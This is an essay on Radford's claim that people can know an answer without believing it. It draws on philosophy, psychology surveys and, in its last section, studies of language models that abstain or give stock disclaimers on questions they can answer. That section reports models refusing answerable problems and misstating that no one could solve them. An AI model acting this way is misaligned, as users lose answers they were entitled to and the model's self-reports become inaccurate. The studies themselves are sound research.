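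Moon requires a convincing counterexample to make it seem that the person *does* remember, so it is not enough if we have no clear opinion. Jean does rather better by this standard than the kidnapped man. After the quiz, Tom could naturally say "You remember more than you think", and he would not take it back if Jean insisted that he had been guessing. But a critic might suspect that in a quiz "remember" just means "can give the right answer", as Lehrer suspected of "know".

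In another of Bernecker's examples, a man has learned that the Colosseum was completed in AD 80. As a practical joke, his friends give him plausible but misleading evidence that the right year is AD 90. He still believes that it was AD 80, but he is no longer justified in believing it. Bernecker concludes that he remembers the date but no longer knows it, while Moon denies that he remembers it. Either way he does not know it, which is a problem for Radford, because this man at least believes the right answer. Radford would have to say that he still knows the date, since he learned it, has kept it, and would give it if asked. That is not absurd, but it means that evidence against a fact would matter very little on Radford's view.

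Moon also argues from language. "I remember that p, but I don't believe that p" sounds inconsistent. Bernecker replies that people who claim to remember something present themselves as convinced of it, so they cannot then deny believing it. This would explain the oddity even if remembering did not require belief. Moon grants that this explains part of the oddity, but notes that the third person sounds wrong too. It is odd to say that Laura remembers that we should turn left at the stop sign but doesn't believe that we should, even though Laura is not claiming anything. But it is not odd to say that Jean remembers when Elizabeth died but thinks he is guessing. That sentence describes much the same state of mind, so we should be careful about relying on how any one of these sentences sounds.

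### The painter

In 1966, the year of Radford's article, C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published an example of someone who seems to remember without believing. Hoerl (2014) quotes their description in *Remembering Events*. Someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard in detail, including the shape and colour of the house and the clothes people are wearing, and sincerely thinks he has made it up. His parents recognise a farm he saw only once, in his childhood. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering the scene, because nothing else would explain why the picture is so like the farm.

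The argument resembles the one from Jean's score, since both men get too much right for it to be luck. But it is harder to infer knowing from remembering in the painter's case. If a neighbour asked the painter whether there had ever been such a farm, he would say he had invented it, and it would be strange to insist that he knows there was one. So if he does remember, it seems a person can remember without knowing, and Radford needs to say what Jean has that the painter lacks.

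One answer is that the painter and Jean remember different kinds of thing. Moon distinguishes remembering a fact from remembering an event. His students can remember that Plato was a student of Socrates, but they cannot remember Plato being a student of Socrates, because they never met either man. The painter did see the farm, so he might remember the scene without remembering *that* there was a farm with a house of that colour. Williamson's principle covers only remembering facts, so the painter is not a counterexample to it. Jean never met Elizabeth, so if he remembers anything about her death, it must be a fact.

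The two men also have different aims. Jean is trying to give the right year, however little hope he has of succeeding, and his memory helps him, whereas the painter is trying to invent something, and his memory makes him fail. The painter would be more like Jean if his parents had asked him the colour of the house on a farm they once visited, and he had said "Red, but I'm only guessing." Anyone who thinks that Jean knows the date should probably say that this painter knows the colour of the house.

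Hoerl thinks that Martin and Deutscher have misdescribed their example. In his view, the painter consciously uses retained knowledge of what certain things look like, but he does not remember the visit to the farm, so he fails to notice that his picture is not entirely imaginary. Hoerl denies that anyone can remember a past event unconsciously. If people could, there would have to be some feature of conscious remembering by which we tell that we are remembering. Hume thought this feature was the vividness of the image and Russell thought it was a sense of familiarity, but Hoerl thinks such attempts to identify it fail. He holds that remembering an event is something we do, and that we know we are doing it in the same way we generally know what we are doing.

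A critic of Radford might try to describe Jean in the same way, by saying that Jean has retained a connection between Elizabeth and the number 1603 but does not remember that Elizabeth died then. This is less convincing than Hoerl's description of the painter. Someone can know what a sort of farmhouse looks like without connecting it with any particular farm, whereas Jean gives 1603 when Tom asks about Elizabeth's death and 1066 when he asks about William's landing. Nor can the critic use Hoerl's claim that remembering is a conscious activity, because that claim is about events in one's own past. A sleeping woman still remembers that Paris is the capital of France, though she is not doing anything.

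### Lehrer and Richard's definition

Lehrer later found a way to accept Radford's premise while rejecting his conclusion. In *Remembering without knowing*, Lehrer and Richard (1975) give four counterexamples to the natural view that to remember something is to know it, to have known it before, and not to have forgotten it. They propose a definition that does not mention knowledge, on which a person remembers that p if and only if the thought or conviction that p comes from memory and p is true. When Tom presses Jean for an answer, the true thought that Elizabeth died in 1603 presumably comes to Jean from memory, so he remembers that she died then. But since the definition requires only a thought, it does not follow that he knows it.

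*Some Remarks on Lehrer and Richard's 'Remembering Without Knowing'* rejects the counterexamples one by one. The definition also seems too generous. Suppose a woman once read a novel in which it rains in London on a particular day in 1850. Years later, the thought that it rained there that day comes to her from her memory of the novel, and by coincidence it did. She remembers that it rained in the novel, but it would be odd to say she remembers that it really rained. Bernecker is willing to accept something similar. In his example, you have good reason to believe that a certain person has borrowed the library's copy of a book by Caesar. You are wrong, but the person borrows it later. Bernecker sees no reason to deny that you can then remember that the person has borrowed it. Moon thinks you do not remember it, which seems the more natural verdict.

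Radford's own account of remembering avoids these problems, because he requires Jean to have learned the date. It also suggests a better argument that Jean knows the date. Jean presumably knew it at school. People normally stop knowing a fact because they forget it or come across evidence against it. Jean has forgotten the lessons but not the date, so a critic who says that he no longer knows it should explain how he lost the knowledge.

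Critics can try to explain this by pointing to Jean's doubts, but the painter's case is a more direct reply. As a child in the farmyard, he knew what colour the house was. He still has a trace of what he saw, and it affects what he does, but he no longer seems to know that there was a house of that colour. So a person can keep a trace of something they once knew and lose the knowledge. If Jean's trace is better than the painter's, this must be because it lets him answer questions correctly, so we have to ask how well it does so.

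### How much of Jean's score comes from memory

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Tom asks Jean ten questions, each with 20 answers that Jean would find plausible. If Jean chose among them at random every time, his chance of getting five or more right would be about 6 in 100,000. So if he gets five right, he is almost certainly relying on memory, unless he has some other way of narrowing down the dates.

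We can also estimate how much he remembers. Let k be the share of the answers that Jean remembers, and suppose that he guesses the rest at random from n options. His accuracy a, the share of his answers that we should expect to be right, is then

a = k + (1 − k)/n

If a is 0.5 and n is 20, k is about 0.47. Jean guesses the other 53% of his answers, and one in 20 of those guesses is right, so guessing adds less than three percentage points to his score. About 95% of his right answers come from memory.

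The number of options makes a large difference. If Tom had offered four dates for each question, the same score would mean that Jean remembered only a third of the answers and that a third of his right answers were lucky guesses. With two options, we would expect him to get half the answers right without remembering anything. Ten questions are also too few for a precise estimate. Someone who gets only 30% of answers right in the long run would still get five or more right about 15% of the time. But with 20 options, about 88% of that person's right answers would still come from memory.

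So once we learn that "1603" is right, we have good reason to think Jean remembered it. Yet only half of his answers are right. Someone who thinks knowledge depends on where this particular answer came from will give more weight to the 95%, while someone who thinks it depends on how reliably Jean answers such questions will give more weight to the 50%.

Tom should care about the 50% if he wants to learn history from Jean. If he wrote down all ten answers and gave them to a friend, half of what the friend read would be false. The 95% is more useful for explaining why Jean said "1603", because it means he was probably not just lucky. It would not help Jean, because it applies only to answers that we already know are right. Before anyone has checked an answer, the chance that he remembered it is only 47%. If Tom told Jean that five of his answers were right but not which five, Jean could reasonably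 have a credence of about 0.5 in each, which is more confidence than he has now but no better than a coin toss.

Radford's defender can still count each date as a separate piece of knowledge. A pupil who has learned half of a list of French words will get about half right in a test, and her teacher will say that she knows half the list. But she can usually tell the words she has learned from the ones she is making up, and Jean cannot tell which of his dates he has learned. He is more like a traveller using a railway timetable in which half of the pages are misprinted. If she happens to read a correct page but cannot tell it from the others, most people would hesitate to say that she knows when the train leaves. Radford can object that the traveller could just as easily have read a false time in the timetable, whereas the answers Jean remembers are all true and he makes up the rest.

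That objection relies on the illustration's assumption that Jean's memory is never wrong. He could get the same score by answering every question from memory and misremembering half of the dates. All of his right answers would then come from memory, but a memory that is right only half the time does much less to support the claim that he knows. We cannot tell from his score which description is correct, but we might be able to by asking him again on later days. A wrong answer he had picked at random from 20 would probably change, while a date he had misremembered would probably stay the same.

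Kate does better than Jean on both figures, but we would still need to know how often she is right when she panics and feels that she is guessing about material she has revised.

### Experiments on people who feel they are guessing

Psychologists have tested whether memory can guide people's choices while they think they are guessing. In *Accurate forced-choice recognition without awareness of memory retrieval*, Voss, Baym and Paller (2008) had participants study kaleidoscope images, abstract patterns that are hard to name. After a short delay, participants saw each image beside a new, very similar one and had to pick the old one. They found this very difficult. But according to a summary in Voss and Paller's *Recognition without awareness* (2009), they were right over 80% of the time when they said they were guessing. When they reported some confidence, they did only slightly better than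 the 50% expected from chance.

The same formula applies to these guesses. If some came from memory and were all correct, and the rest were random, an accuracy of 0.8 with two options gives k = 0.6. Three quarters of the correct guesses would then have come from memory.

Participants also did better with images they had studied while doing another task, although divided attention usually makes conscious memory worse. Voss and Paller think that the participants relied on *fluency*, the greater ease with which people take in something they have already seen. When the images were side by side, the old one would be slightly easier to take in, and this could influence the choice without feeling like remembering. Accuracy was much lower when the images appeared one at a time, so that participants could not compare them directly. The effect also appeared only when a signal limited how long participants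 could search their memories before answering.

In a further experiment, reported in *An electrophysiological signature of unconscious recognition memory*, Voss and Paller looked for signs of this in the brains of twelve people. While studying half of the images, participants also listened to spoken digits and pressed a button to show whether the previous digit was odd or even. After choosing an image in the test, they reported whether they remembered details of having seen it, just knew that they had, or were guessing. They were more accurate when they guessed than when they "just knew".

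The experimenters also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Between 200 and 400 milliseconds after an image appeared, old images that participants correctly guessed produced a more negative voltage than new images. Images they remembered or just knew produced a more positive one. This suggests that the guesses were not simply a weaker form of conscious recognition. But Voss and Paller admit that people are not perfect judges of their own awareness, so some of the "guesses" may have involved a faint sense of having seen the image before.

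Jeneson, Kirwan and Squire (2010) could not reproduce the effect. Voss and Paller (2010), in *What makes recognition without awareness appear to be elusive?*, replied that the effect depends on how participants approach the task. Participants' guesses were accurate when the experimenters encouraged guessing, but when the experimenters encouraged confidence instead, guesses were no better than chance, as Jeneson and colleagues had found.

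This reply explains why another laboratory might miss the effect, but it also makes the effect harder to interpret. People encouraged to guess may say "guess" even when one image seems slightly more familiar, while people encouraged to be confident may say it only when they have no idea at all. Guesses would then be more accurate in the first group even if both groups remembered equally well and were equally aware of remembering. This difference in how people use the word "guess" would not explain why guesses were *more* accurate than confident choices, but that is the most surprising part of the finding and most needs independent confirmation.

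Later experiments give some support to the idea of memory without awareness. In *Implicit Recognition Based on Lateralized Perceptual Fluency*, a 2012 kaleidoscope study from the same group, participants saw each image to the left or right of centre. Their guesses were most accurate when an image returned on the side where they had first seen it, as we would expect if they were relying on a visual effect of having seen it before. In *Recognizing the unconscious*, Chong, Husain and Rosenthal (2014) ran eight experiments with 144 people and found accurate recognition even when participants had not consciously seen the original item, the test item, or either of them. If so, memory can guide people who were never aware of what they were remembering. But such people are worse candidates for knowledge than Jean, who at least learned the date consciously.

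Voss, Lucas and Paller (2012), in *More than a feeling*, argue that unconscious memory often affects tests that are supposed to measure only conscious memory. They also discuss the familiar experience of seeing your butcher on a bus and feeling sure that you know him, but being unable to think who he is. This is almost the reverse of Jean's case, since Jean has the information without the feeling of knowing it. The feeling is therefore an imperfect guide to what a person has retained, whether or not the kaleidoscope results hold up.

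Still, recognising a picture is very different from recalling a date. Jean has to come up with the year himself, many years after his lessons. He isn't shown 1603 and 1605, so he cannot compare how easily he takes in each one, as someone shown two similar images can. Craik, Rose and Gopie (2015), in another paper called *Recognition without awareness*, used words, which are more like dates than patterns are, but their participants also had to recognise something in front of them. These experiments are more relevant to the variation in which Kate picks 1603 from a list because it looks familiar.

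The experiments support Radford's point that people can be wrong when they sincerely say they are guessing, but they don't show that Jean knows the date. Voss and Paller write that people can tell old images from new ones "without necessarily knowing it", and philosophers could disagree about what "it" refers to. Radford could say that a participant knows which image is old but doesn't know that she knows, while Lehrer could say that she picks the old image without knowing which one it is. Her guesses are right four times out of five, and most of the right ones probably come from memory, so she does well on both figures we compared in Jean's case. Anyone who still hesitates to say that she knows must think knowledge requires something besides memory and a good record.

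## What ordinary speakers say about the examinee

Philosophers who disagree about the examinee have often appealed to how people talk. Radford thought that his dispute with his critics depended on when English speakers "say or would say that someone knows" something. Rose and Schaffer report that most of the others accepted this. But the philosophers disagreed about what speakers would say, and nobody asked speakers, perhaps because the philosophers assumed that, as native speakers themselves, they didn't need to.

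Usage is relevant because the entailment thesis is usually a claim about what the words mean. If knowing involves believing, just as being a bachelor involves being unmarried, then people who understand "know" and "believe" should rarely say that somebody knows something but doesn't believe it. We would not survey the public to find out whether water is H2O, because a person can talk about water all their life without suspecting that it is.

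### Thirty people for each question

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) asked passers-by on the campus of the University of Wisconsin at Madison to read one story and answer one yes-or-no question about it. Those who read Kate's story were asked "Did Kate know that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603?" or the same question with "believe" or "think" in place of "know". Thirty people answered each version, and 87% said that Kate knew it, 37% that she believed it and 77% that she thought it.

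Each person answered only one question, so these figures do not directly show how many people would say that Kate knew the date without believing it. If the groups were alike, at least 50% would, because 87% ascribed knowledge and only 37% ascribed belief, and at most 63% would, because that is the share who denied belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel estimate "perhaps about half". But with only 30 people in each group, the real gap between the two percentages could easily be 20 points larger or smaller.

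Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested whether people avoid saying that Kate "believes" her answer only because the word is weaker than "know" and would suggest that she did not know it. In one story, a man watches a tree fall over in his back yard. Nearly everyone agreed that he believed it had fallen, although he plainly knew that it had. In a new version of Kate's story, she wrongly answers "1613", so she could not know it. If people had only been avoiding the weaker word, many more of them should now have said that she believed her answer, but only 27% did.

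The story about the tree is the better check. Kate had studied the right date, so anyone who thinks she still believes, somewhere in her mind, that Elizabeth died in 1603 will deny that she believes the date was 1613.

The 27% who said that Kate believed the date was 1613 were eight people. Unless they supposed that she had memorised the wrong year, they must have thought she believed it just because she wrote it down. When she wrote "1603", eleven people said that she believed it, only three more. It looks as though Kate's memory of the date had little effect on whether people thought she believed it, though groups this small can hide a real difference.

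The 77% who said that Kate thought it are harder to interpret. Philosophers often treat "think" and "believe" as synonyms, and if they are, most people take Kate to believe the date. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some respondents took "think" to mean something like "guess". In three of their other stories, people gave similar answers for the two words, so "think" may have had an unusual meaning in Kate's story. Holguín's view that we can think something with very little confidence fits the 77% well, but his suggestion that thinking is believing does not fit the 37% who said she believed it. The 77% may also be too high. When Mark Phelan repeated every version of the survey about Kate, he got similar results except that only 50% said she thought it.

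### Asking the same person both questions

Rose and Schaffer gave the original story to 35 people and asked each whether Kate knew the date and whether she believed it. Eighteen, just over half, said that she knew it but did not believe it. That share is about what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had estimated, and it is stronger evidence than theirs because the same people answered both questions and could have noticed a conflict. The order of the questions made no detectable difference.

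Respondents might still have been describing things from Kate's point of view, as we sometimes do when we say that people in the Middle Ages knew that the earth was flat. They might have thought that Kate both knew and believed the date, but answered "no" about belief because Kate herself would have. To test this, Rose and Schaffer asked one group whether Kate *actually* knew and actually believed the date, and another group whether she *thought* that she knew it and thought that she believed it.

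In the group that judged what Kate actually knew and believed, 16 out of 32 still said that she knew the date without believing it, a majority of the 26 who denied that she believed it. (The article's main text says that 62% of those 26 denied knowledge, but the counts in its footnote show that 62% ascribed it.) In the group that took Kate's point of view, 17 out of 33 answered "no" to both questions, and only eight gave the answer that Radford would give. So people who spoke for Kate would not have produced the original result.

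Fourteen of those 33 people said Kate thought she knew the date, although in the story she tells herself that she will just have to guess. They may have been thinking of her confidence before the teacher spoke, or they may have misread the question. We should expect a few stray answers like this in all these surveys.

### Changing the question about belief

Rose and Schaffer suspect that many respondents, like the philosophers before them, had occurrent belief in mind. Suppose half of the respondents took "believe" in this sense, while the other half took it to mean dispositional belief and thought Kate believed the date if they thought she knew it. If 87% ascribed knowledge, about 43% would then ascribe belief, which is not far from the 37% who did. However, respondents could only answer "yes" or "no", so they might also have divided like this if Kate is an in-between case of belief.

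So Rose and Schaffer tried to get people to think of dispositional belief. In one survey they asked whether Kate still believed the date, and explained in brackets that this meant she "still held the information in her mind even if she could not access it". In another they kept the original question but added Dave, who revised with Kate but has slept through his alarm and is in bed during the exam. People said whether Dave, despite being asleep, believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and then answered the two questions about Kate. The table compares these surveys with the earlier ones, using Rose and Schaffer's counts.

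| Version | Knows and believes | Knows but does not believe | Believes but does not know | Neither | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 29% | 51% | 11% | 9% | 35 |
| "Actually" knew and believed | 13% | 50% | 6% | 31% | 32 |
| "Believe" explained in brackets | 61% | 20% | 13% | 7% | 46 |
| After the question about Dave | 47% | 19% | 11% | 23% | 53 |

In a further survey, Rose and Schaffer used the original story and asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" that Elizabeth died in 1603. This time 55% said both that she knew it and that she was disposed to believe it. Rose and Schaffer conclude that people agree with the entailment thesis once they have the right sense of "believe" in mind.

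The explanation in brackets may have given "believe" a new meaning, a worry Joshua Knobe raised. If a questionnaire explained that "rich" meant owning a bicycle, most people would agree that many students are rich, and we would learn nothing about what "rich" means. Likewise, people who said that Kate believed the date in the sense explained may have meant only that she had it in her memory, which Radford would accept. The word "still", which was not in the original question, also suggests that nothing has changed since she revised.

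The explanation also does not match Rose and Schaffer's own definition of dispositional belief, because information that Kate cannot access is hardly available for endorsement. Someone could hold the date in her mind and still reject it if she heard it.

The phrase "disposed to believe" has a different problem. On Audi's distinction, a person can be disposed to believe something without yet believing it, so Radford could agree with the 55% and still say that the examinee does not believe the answer.

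The version with Dave is more useful because it leaves the question about Kate unchanged. Rose and Schaffer had doubted that such a small change would work, but 83% said that Dave believed the date, and 47% said that Kate both knew and believed it, compared with 29% in the original version. This is good evidence that people ordinarily use "believe" in a sense that applies to someone who is asleep, and that some will apply that sense to Kate after a reminder.

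But 44 of the 53 people (83%) said that Dave believed the date, and only 31 said that Kate did. So at least 13 people said that Dave believed it and Kate did not. If panic merely masks a belief, these people should have given the same answer about Kate and Dave. They may have gone back to thinking about how Kate felt, or thought that panic had changed her in a way that sleep had not changed Dave.

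The share who said Kate knew the date without believing it fell by 32 points between the original version and the one with Dave, but the share who said she both knew and believed it rose by only 18. A rise in the share who said she did neither accounts for most of the remaining 14 points. That answer is compatible with the entailment thesis, but it is not Rose and Schaffer's view. Different people answered the two versions, so part of these changes may be due to chance.

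With each of the new wordings, between a fifth and a quarter of people still said that Kate knew the date but denied that she believed it, or was disposed to believe it. Rose and Schaffer suspect that this is mostly noise, though they allow that some people may have taken "believe" in another sense or may disagree with the thesis. Noise is a good explanation for the survey with the brackets. Taken literally, nine people there said that Kate knew the date but no longer had it in her mind, which even Radford would deny. The same pair of answers makes sense in the version with Dave, so we have less reason to dismiss it there.

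### What a divided public can show

People were more consistent about knowledge than about belief. Whenever they gave their own view of whether Kate knew the date, between 63% and 87% said she did. The share who said she believed it ranged from 19%, when they were asked whether she actually believed it, to 74%, when the question included an explanation of "believe" in brackets.

These surveys are a problem for philosophers who deny that Kate knows. Those philosophers cannot appeal to Lehrer's looser sense of "knowing the correct answer", because the surveys asked whether Kate knew *that* Elizabeth died in 1603, and most people said yes. The surveys are less of a problem for Lehrer's claim about Jean, because Jean gets half of his answers wrong and people might judge him quite differently.

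A survey may seem irrelevant to the entailment thesis, which is a claim about what is necessarily so. The thesis is false if there is a genuine counterexample, but most people could fail to recognise one, or could be mistaken in saying that Kate knows without believing. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel mention that non-philosophers sometimes deny that knowledge requires truth, a denial few philosophers would accept. A man whose team has just won may say "I just knew we were going to lose", but he would probably take back "knew" if someone pressed him.

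Some people said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it. We do not know whether they would change either answer if they saw the two together, and it would help to ask them. If most kept both answers, it would be harder to argue that they had answered by mistake.

If most people say that Kate both knows and believes the date, that does not establish the thesis either. Rose and Schaffer describe their results as confirming it, but such a majority suggests at most that Kate is not a counterexample, and someone else might be.

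Surveys can show more about whether the thesis is obvious. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also asked 40 people the general question of whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes. They wanted only to show that Radford's view is not unusual, so that his opponents would have to argue against it, and they warn that their results may be specific to one culture. In *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013), Murray, Sytsma and Livengood surveyed people about other characters and concluded that the thesis does not deserve to be the default view. Buckwalter and colleagues defend the thesis but accept that the original survey was a real test. They say that if as many people had ascribed belief as knowledge, that would have been some evidence that the thesis is obvious.

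Myers-Schulz was even more cautious at first. A commenter on his early blog post *is belief required for knowledge* asked how many philosophical theories of knowledge would be affected if nobody outside philosophy thought knowledge required belief. He replied that he had no commitment on the matter and was mainly interested in how people's judgements about belief affect their judgements about knowledge.

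The effects of wording also suggest that people are divided probably because "believe" is flexible, so the same person may apply it to Kate or withhold it depending on what they have just read. If people simply disagreed about whether knowing requires believing, reading about a sleeping classmate should not change many of their answers. If "believe" is this flexible, we cannot count the 51% as supporters of Radford or the 61% as opponents until we know what kind of belief they had in mind. We would still have to decide which kind knowledge requires. Rose and Schaffer's argument that knowledge requires dispositional belief does not depend on any survey.

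## Language models that can answer correctly but say they do not know

Radford doesn't tell us whether Jean would give the same answers on another day, but researchers can ask a language model the same question as often as they like. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can start a fresh conversation for every question, change one word of the instructions, and inspect the numbers the model computes while answering. In this way they have found many questions that a model answers correctly in one setting and declines to answer in another.

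### Four kinds of case

"The model had the right answer but said it didn't know" can describe several different things:

- A model gives the right answer but reports low confidence in it.
- A model abstains, by choosing "unknown" or "I don't know", on a question it answers correctly when it has no such choice.
- A model gives a wrong answer, but researchers can pick out the right one from its internal states.
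- A model produces a stock disclaimer, which its training has taught it to give to a whole class of questions.

Jean most closely resembles the model that gives a right answer with low stated confidence, since he says "1603" and thinks it is probably wrong. But he first denied knowing any English history, and he answered only because Tom pressed him. A model that abstains, and then answers correctly when it has to choose, goes through much the same steps, provided that the fact was in its training data.

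The other two cases are less like Jean's. In one, the right answer has to be found inside the model, whereas Jean says it aloud. In the other, the model gives a stock disclaimer, which it might produce whatever it had retained. Jean's first denial was just as general, but it was his honest opinion of what he remembered. How often these cases occur does not settle whether a model in any of them knows or believes the answer.

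### An extra option on true-or-false problems

The most detailed study of unnecessary abstention is the 2026 version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Ling, Liu and colleagues. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, in which the model had to decide whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial problems that take up to 20 steps to solve, and half from FOLIO, which has shorter problems in ordinary language. The researchers then ran the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option, which was always wrong because every problem had a definite answer.

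| Model and problem set | Right without "Unknown" | Right with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

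On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems.

Changing the name of the extra option from "Unknown" to "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate of abstention by at most 6.2 points. One response included the explanation that "Cerulean" would be used "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the extra option to a different place in the list, or labelling the options A, B and C, also made little difference.

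But when the researchers added "Unknown" to four-option questions on subjects such as science and medicine, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The easiness of the questions does not fully explain this, because on one set of four-option reasoning problems the models got between 51% and 73% right without the extra option, and still chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time when they had it. Perhaps the difference is that premises can leave a conclusion open, which makes "Unknown" a sensible answer, whereas we expect one of four listed options to be right.

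Ling and colleagues argue that the models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention and are not always expressing genuine uncertainty. The experiment with random words is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. The models treated any spare option as a way of abstaining, but an unsure person might do the same in a quiz where the only alternative to "true" and "false" was "cerulean". To find out whether the models had reason to be unsure, we have to check how well they answer the problems they declined.

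### How many of the declined problems the models could solve

Ling and colleagues took the problems on which the models had abstained and ran them again without the extra option. The models now got about 66% right. That is well above the 50% we would expect from guessing, but many of the right answers must still have been lucky. We can estimate how many with the formula we used to separate what Jean remembered from what he guessed. If the models solve a share k of these problems and choose at random on the rest, then

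0.66 = k + (1 − k)/2

so k is 0.32, which is also the figure that Ling and colleagues reach. Out of every 100 declined problems, the models solve about 32 and guess at the other 68, getting 34 of those right by luck. So only about half of their right answers reflect more than luck.

Accuracy on the declined problems varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and problem set. This implies that the models could solve between 5% and 67% of them. GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest accuracy, on FLD, where abstention was most frequent. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems than it had previously got right. But with two options, its earlier accuracy of 61.9% means that it had solved only about 24% of the problems and guessed the rest, so it had good reason to abstain on about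 three quarters of them. It abstained on 69%, and when it had to answer those problems, it did no better than we would expect from chance.

Ling and colleagues call the overall figure of 32% a strict lower bound, but it depends on the assumption that the models are right half the time on problems they have not solved. The share solved would be only 15% if incomplete reasoning made them right on 60% of those problems, and 43% if faulty reasoning made them right on only 40%.

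Abstaining also worked partly as intended. The models were right about 91% of the time on the problems they still answered, compared with 79% on all the problems before they could abstain. When the researchers used other problems, whose premises do leave the conclusion open, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. They were therefore too cautious with the original problems but did not choose "Unknown" indiscriminately. Most of the abstentions also recurred. When the researchers presented the declined problems three more times, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them.

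The researchers also asked the models to explain their abstentions by choosing one of two reasons, either that the model was incapable of solving the problem or that nobody could have solved it. The models chose the second reason for between 94.6% and 100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and the problem set. This was a mistake, since every problem had an answer. But neither reason allowed for the possibility that the model might have solved the problem if it had tried.

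The answer "Unknown" is also ambiguous. In both problem sets, it is the official label for a conclusion that the premises neither prove nor refute. A model's choice of "Unknown" may therefore be a false claim about the premises rather than a report on its own abilities. Jean, by contrast, thinks that he himself doesn't know when Elizabeth died, and he would not infer that historians don't know either.

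Unlike Jean's questions, these problems also require deduction. The premises contain everything the model needs, so it has to work out the answer rather than remember it. Even when a model would have solved a problem it declined, it may not have had the answer when it abstained.

Ling and colleagues examined the reasoning that the models wrote before abstaining to see whether it already contained the answer. They used another program to judge which conclusion the reasoning supported. It supported the right answer in 40.6% of abstentions, the wrong answer in 37.4%, and neither in the rest. They summarise the study as showing that the reasoning preserves correct answers, but they concede in an appendix that the split between right and wrong answers could easily be even. The models' performance when they had to answer is therefore better evidence that they could solve some of the problems they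 had declined.

### Declining questions about facts

Questions about facts give a closer comparison with Jean. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. They also told GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did, and that "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

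GPT-4o gave 637 right answers at first and 300 afterwards. Assuming it would have repeated its first answers if it had not declined any questions, about 337 of the 566 it declined, or about 60%, were ones it had previously got right. This estimate is rough because the option it first chose was no longer its top choice among the four in almost a fifth of cases.

If all four options were equally plausible, 60% accuracy would mean that GPT-4o remembered about 46% of the answers it had declined to give, and that about three quarters of its correct answers came from memory. But some of the wrong options were not very plausible. For example, a question about who won an award included "Golden Gate" as an option. If GPT-4o could always rule out two options, it remembered only about 19% of the answers, and about a third of its correct answers came from memory. It probably remembered some of the answers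 it had declined to give, but we cannot tell exactly how many.

GPT-4o also did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well. It was right on 69% of the questions it chose to answer, only a little better than the about 60% it had got right among the questions it declined. Jean, similarly, cannot tell the dates he learned from the ones he is making up.

This experiment also shows that a four-option format does not prevent abstention by itself, although Ling and colleagues' results might have suggested that it does. The two studies used different models and questions, but the warning in the instructions probably made a difference too. A model that declines to answer after being told to be very careful may just be following instructions.

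Kumaran and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes a model decline. They took the probability that GPT-4o had assigned to each answer in the first run and adjusted it to match how often the model's answers were right. The lower the adjusted probability, the more likely GPT-4o was to decline the question in the second run. At a probability of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. The difficulty of the question was a much weaker predictor of whether it declined.

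They then changed the confidence of another model, Gemma 3, directly. They measured how its internal activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, and added or subtracted that difference while it processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and only 7.0% when they raised it. With the higher confidence, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so about half of the extra answers were right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing at random among four options.

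Whether a model declines to answer depends partly on its confidence, so it is hard to dismiss abstention as mere habit. How much confidence a model needs before it answers varies greatly between models. Given the same cautious instructions, the four models in the main analysis declined between 27% and 82% of the questions. The researchers left out a fifth model because it declined only 4%.

Raising Gemma's confidence is more like talking Jean into being less modest than like giving Kate a sedative. Neither the intervention on Gemma nor the sedative provides new evidence about the answer, but the sedative would help Kate recall the date, and she would then have a reason to trust it. The intervention seems to have made Gemma more likely to give wrong answers as well as right ones. Similarly, a less modest Jean would be readier to give dates whether or not he remembered them.

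### Stock disclaimers

Training may also lead a model to say it doesn't know before it has properly considered the question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model that could have this effect. The mechanism involves *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default when a user asks a question and leads the model to say that it can't answer. Features for familiar names switch this group off. So the model says which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the features for familiar names while asking about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

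A name's familiarity is only a rough guide to whether the model has retained a particular fact about the person. A model might recognise a name and invent the fact instead of saying that it does not know. It might also fail to recognise a name and decline a question it could have answered, in which case its disclaimer would conceal a right answer. But the model might never have produced that answer even as a guess, whereas Jean thinks of 1603 and only then doubts it.

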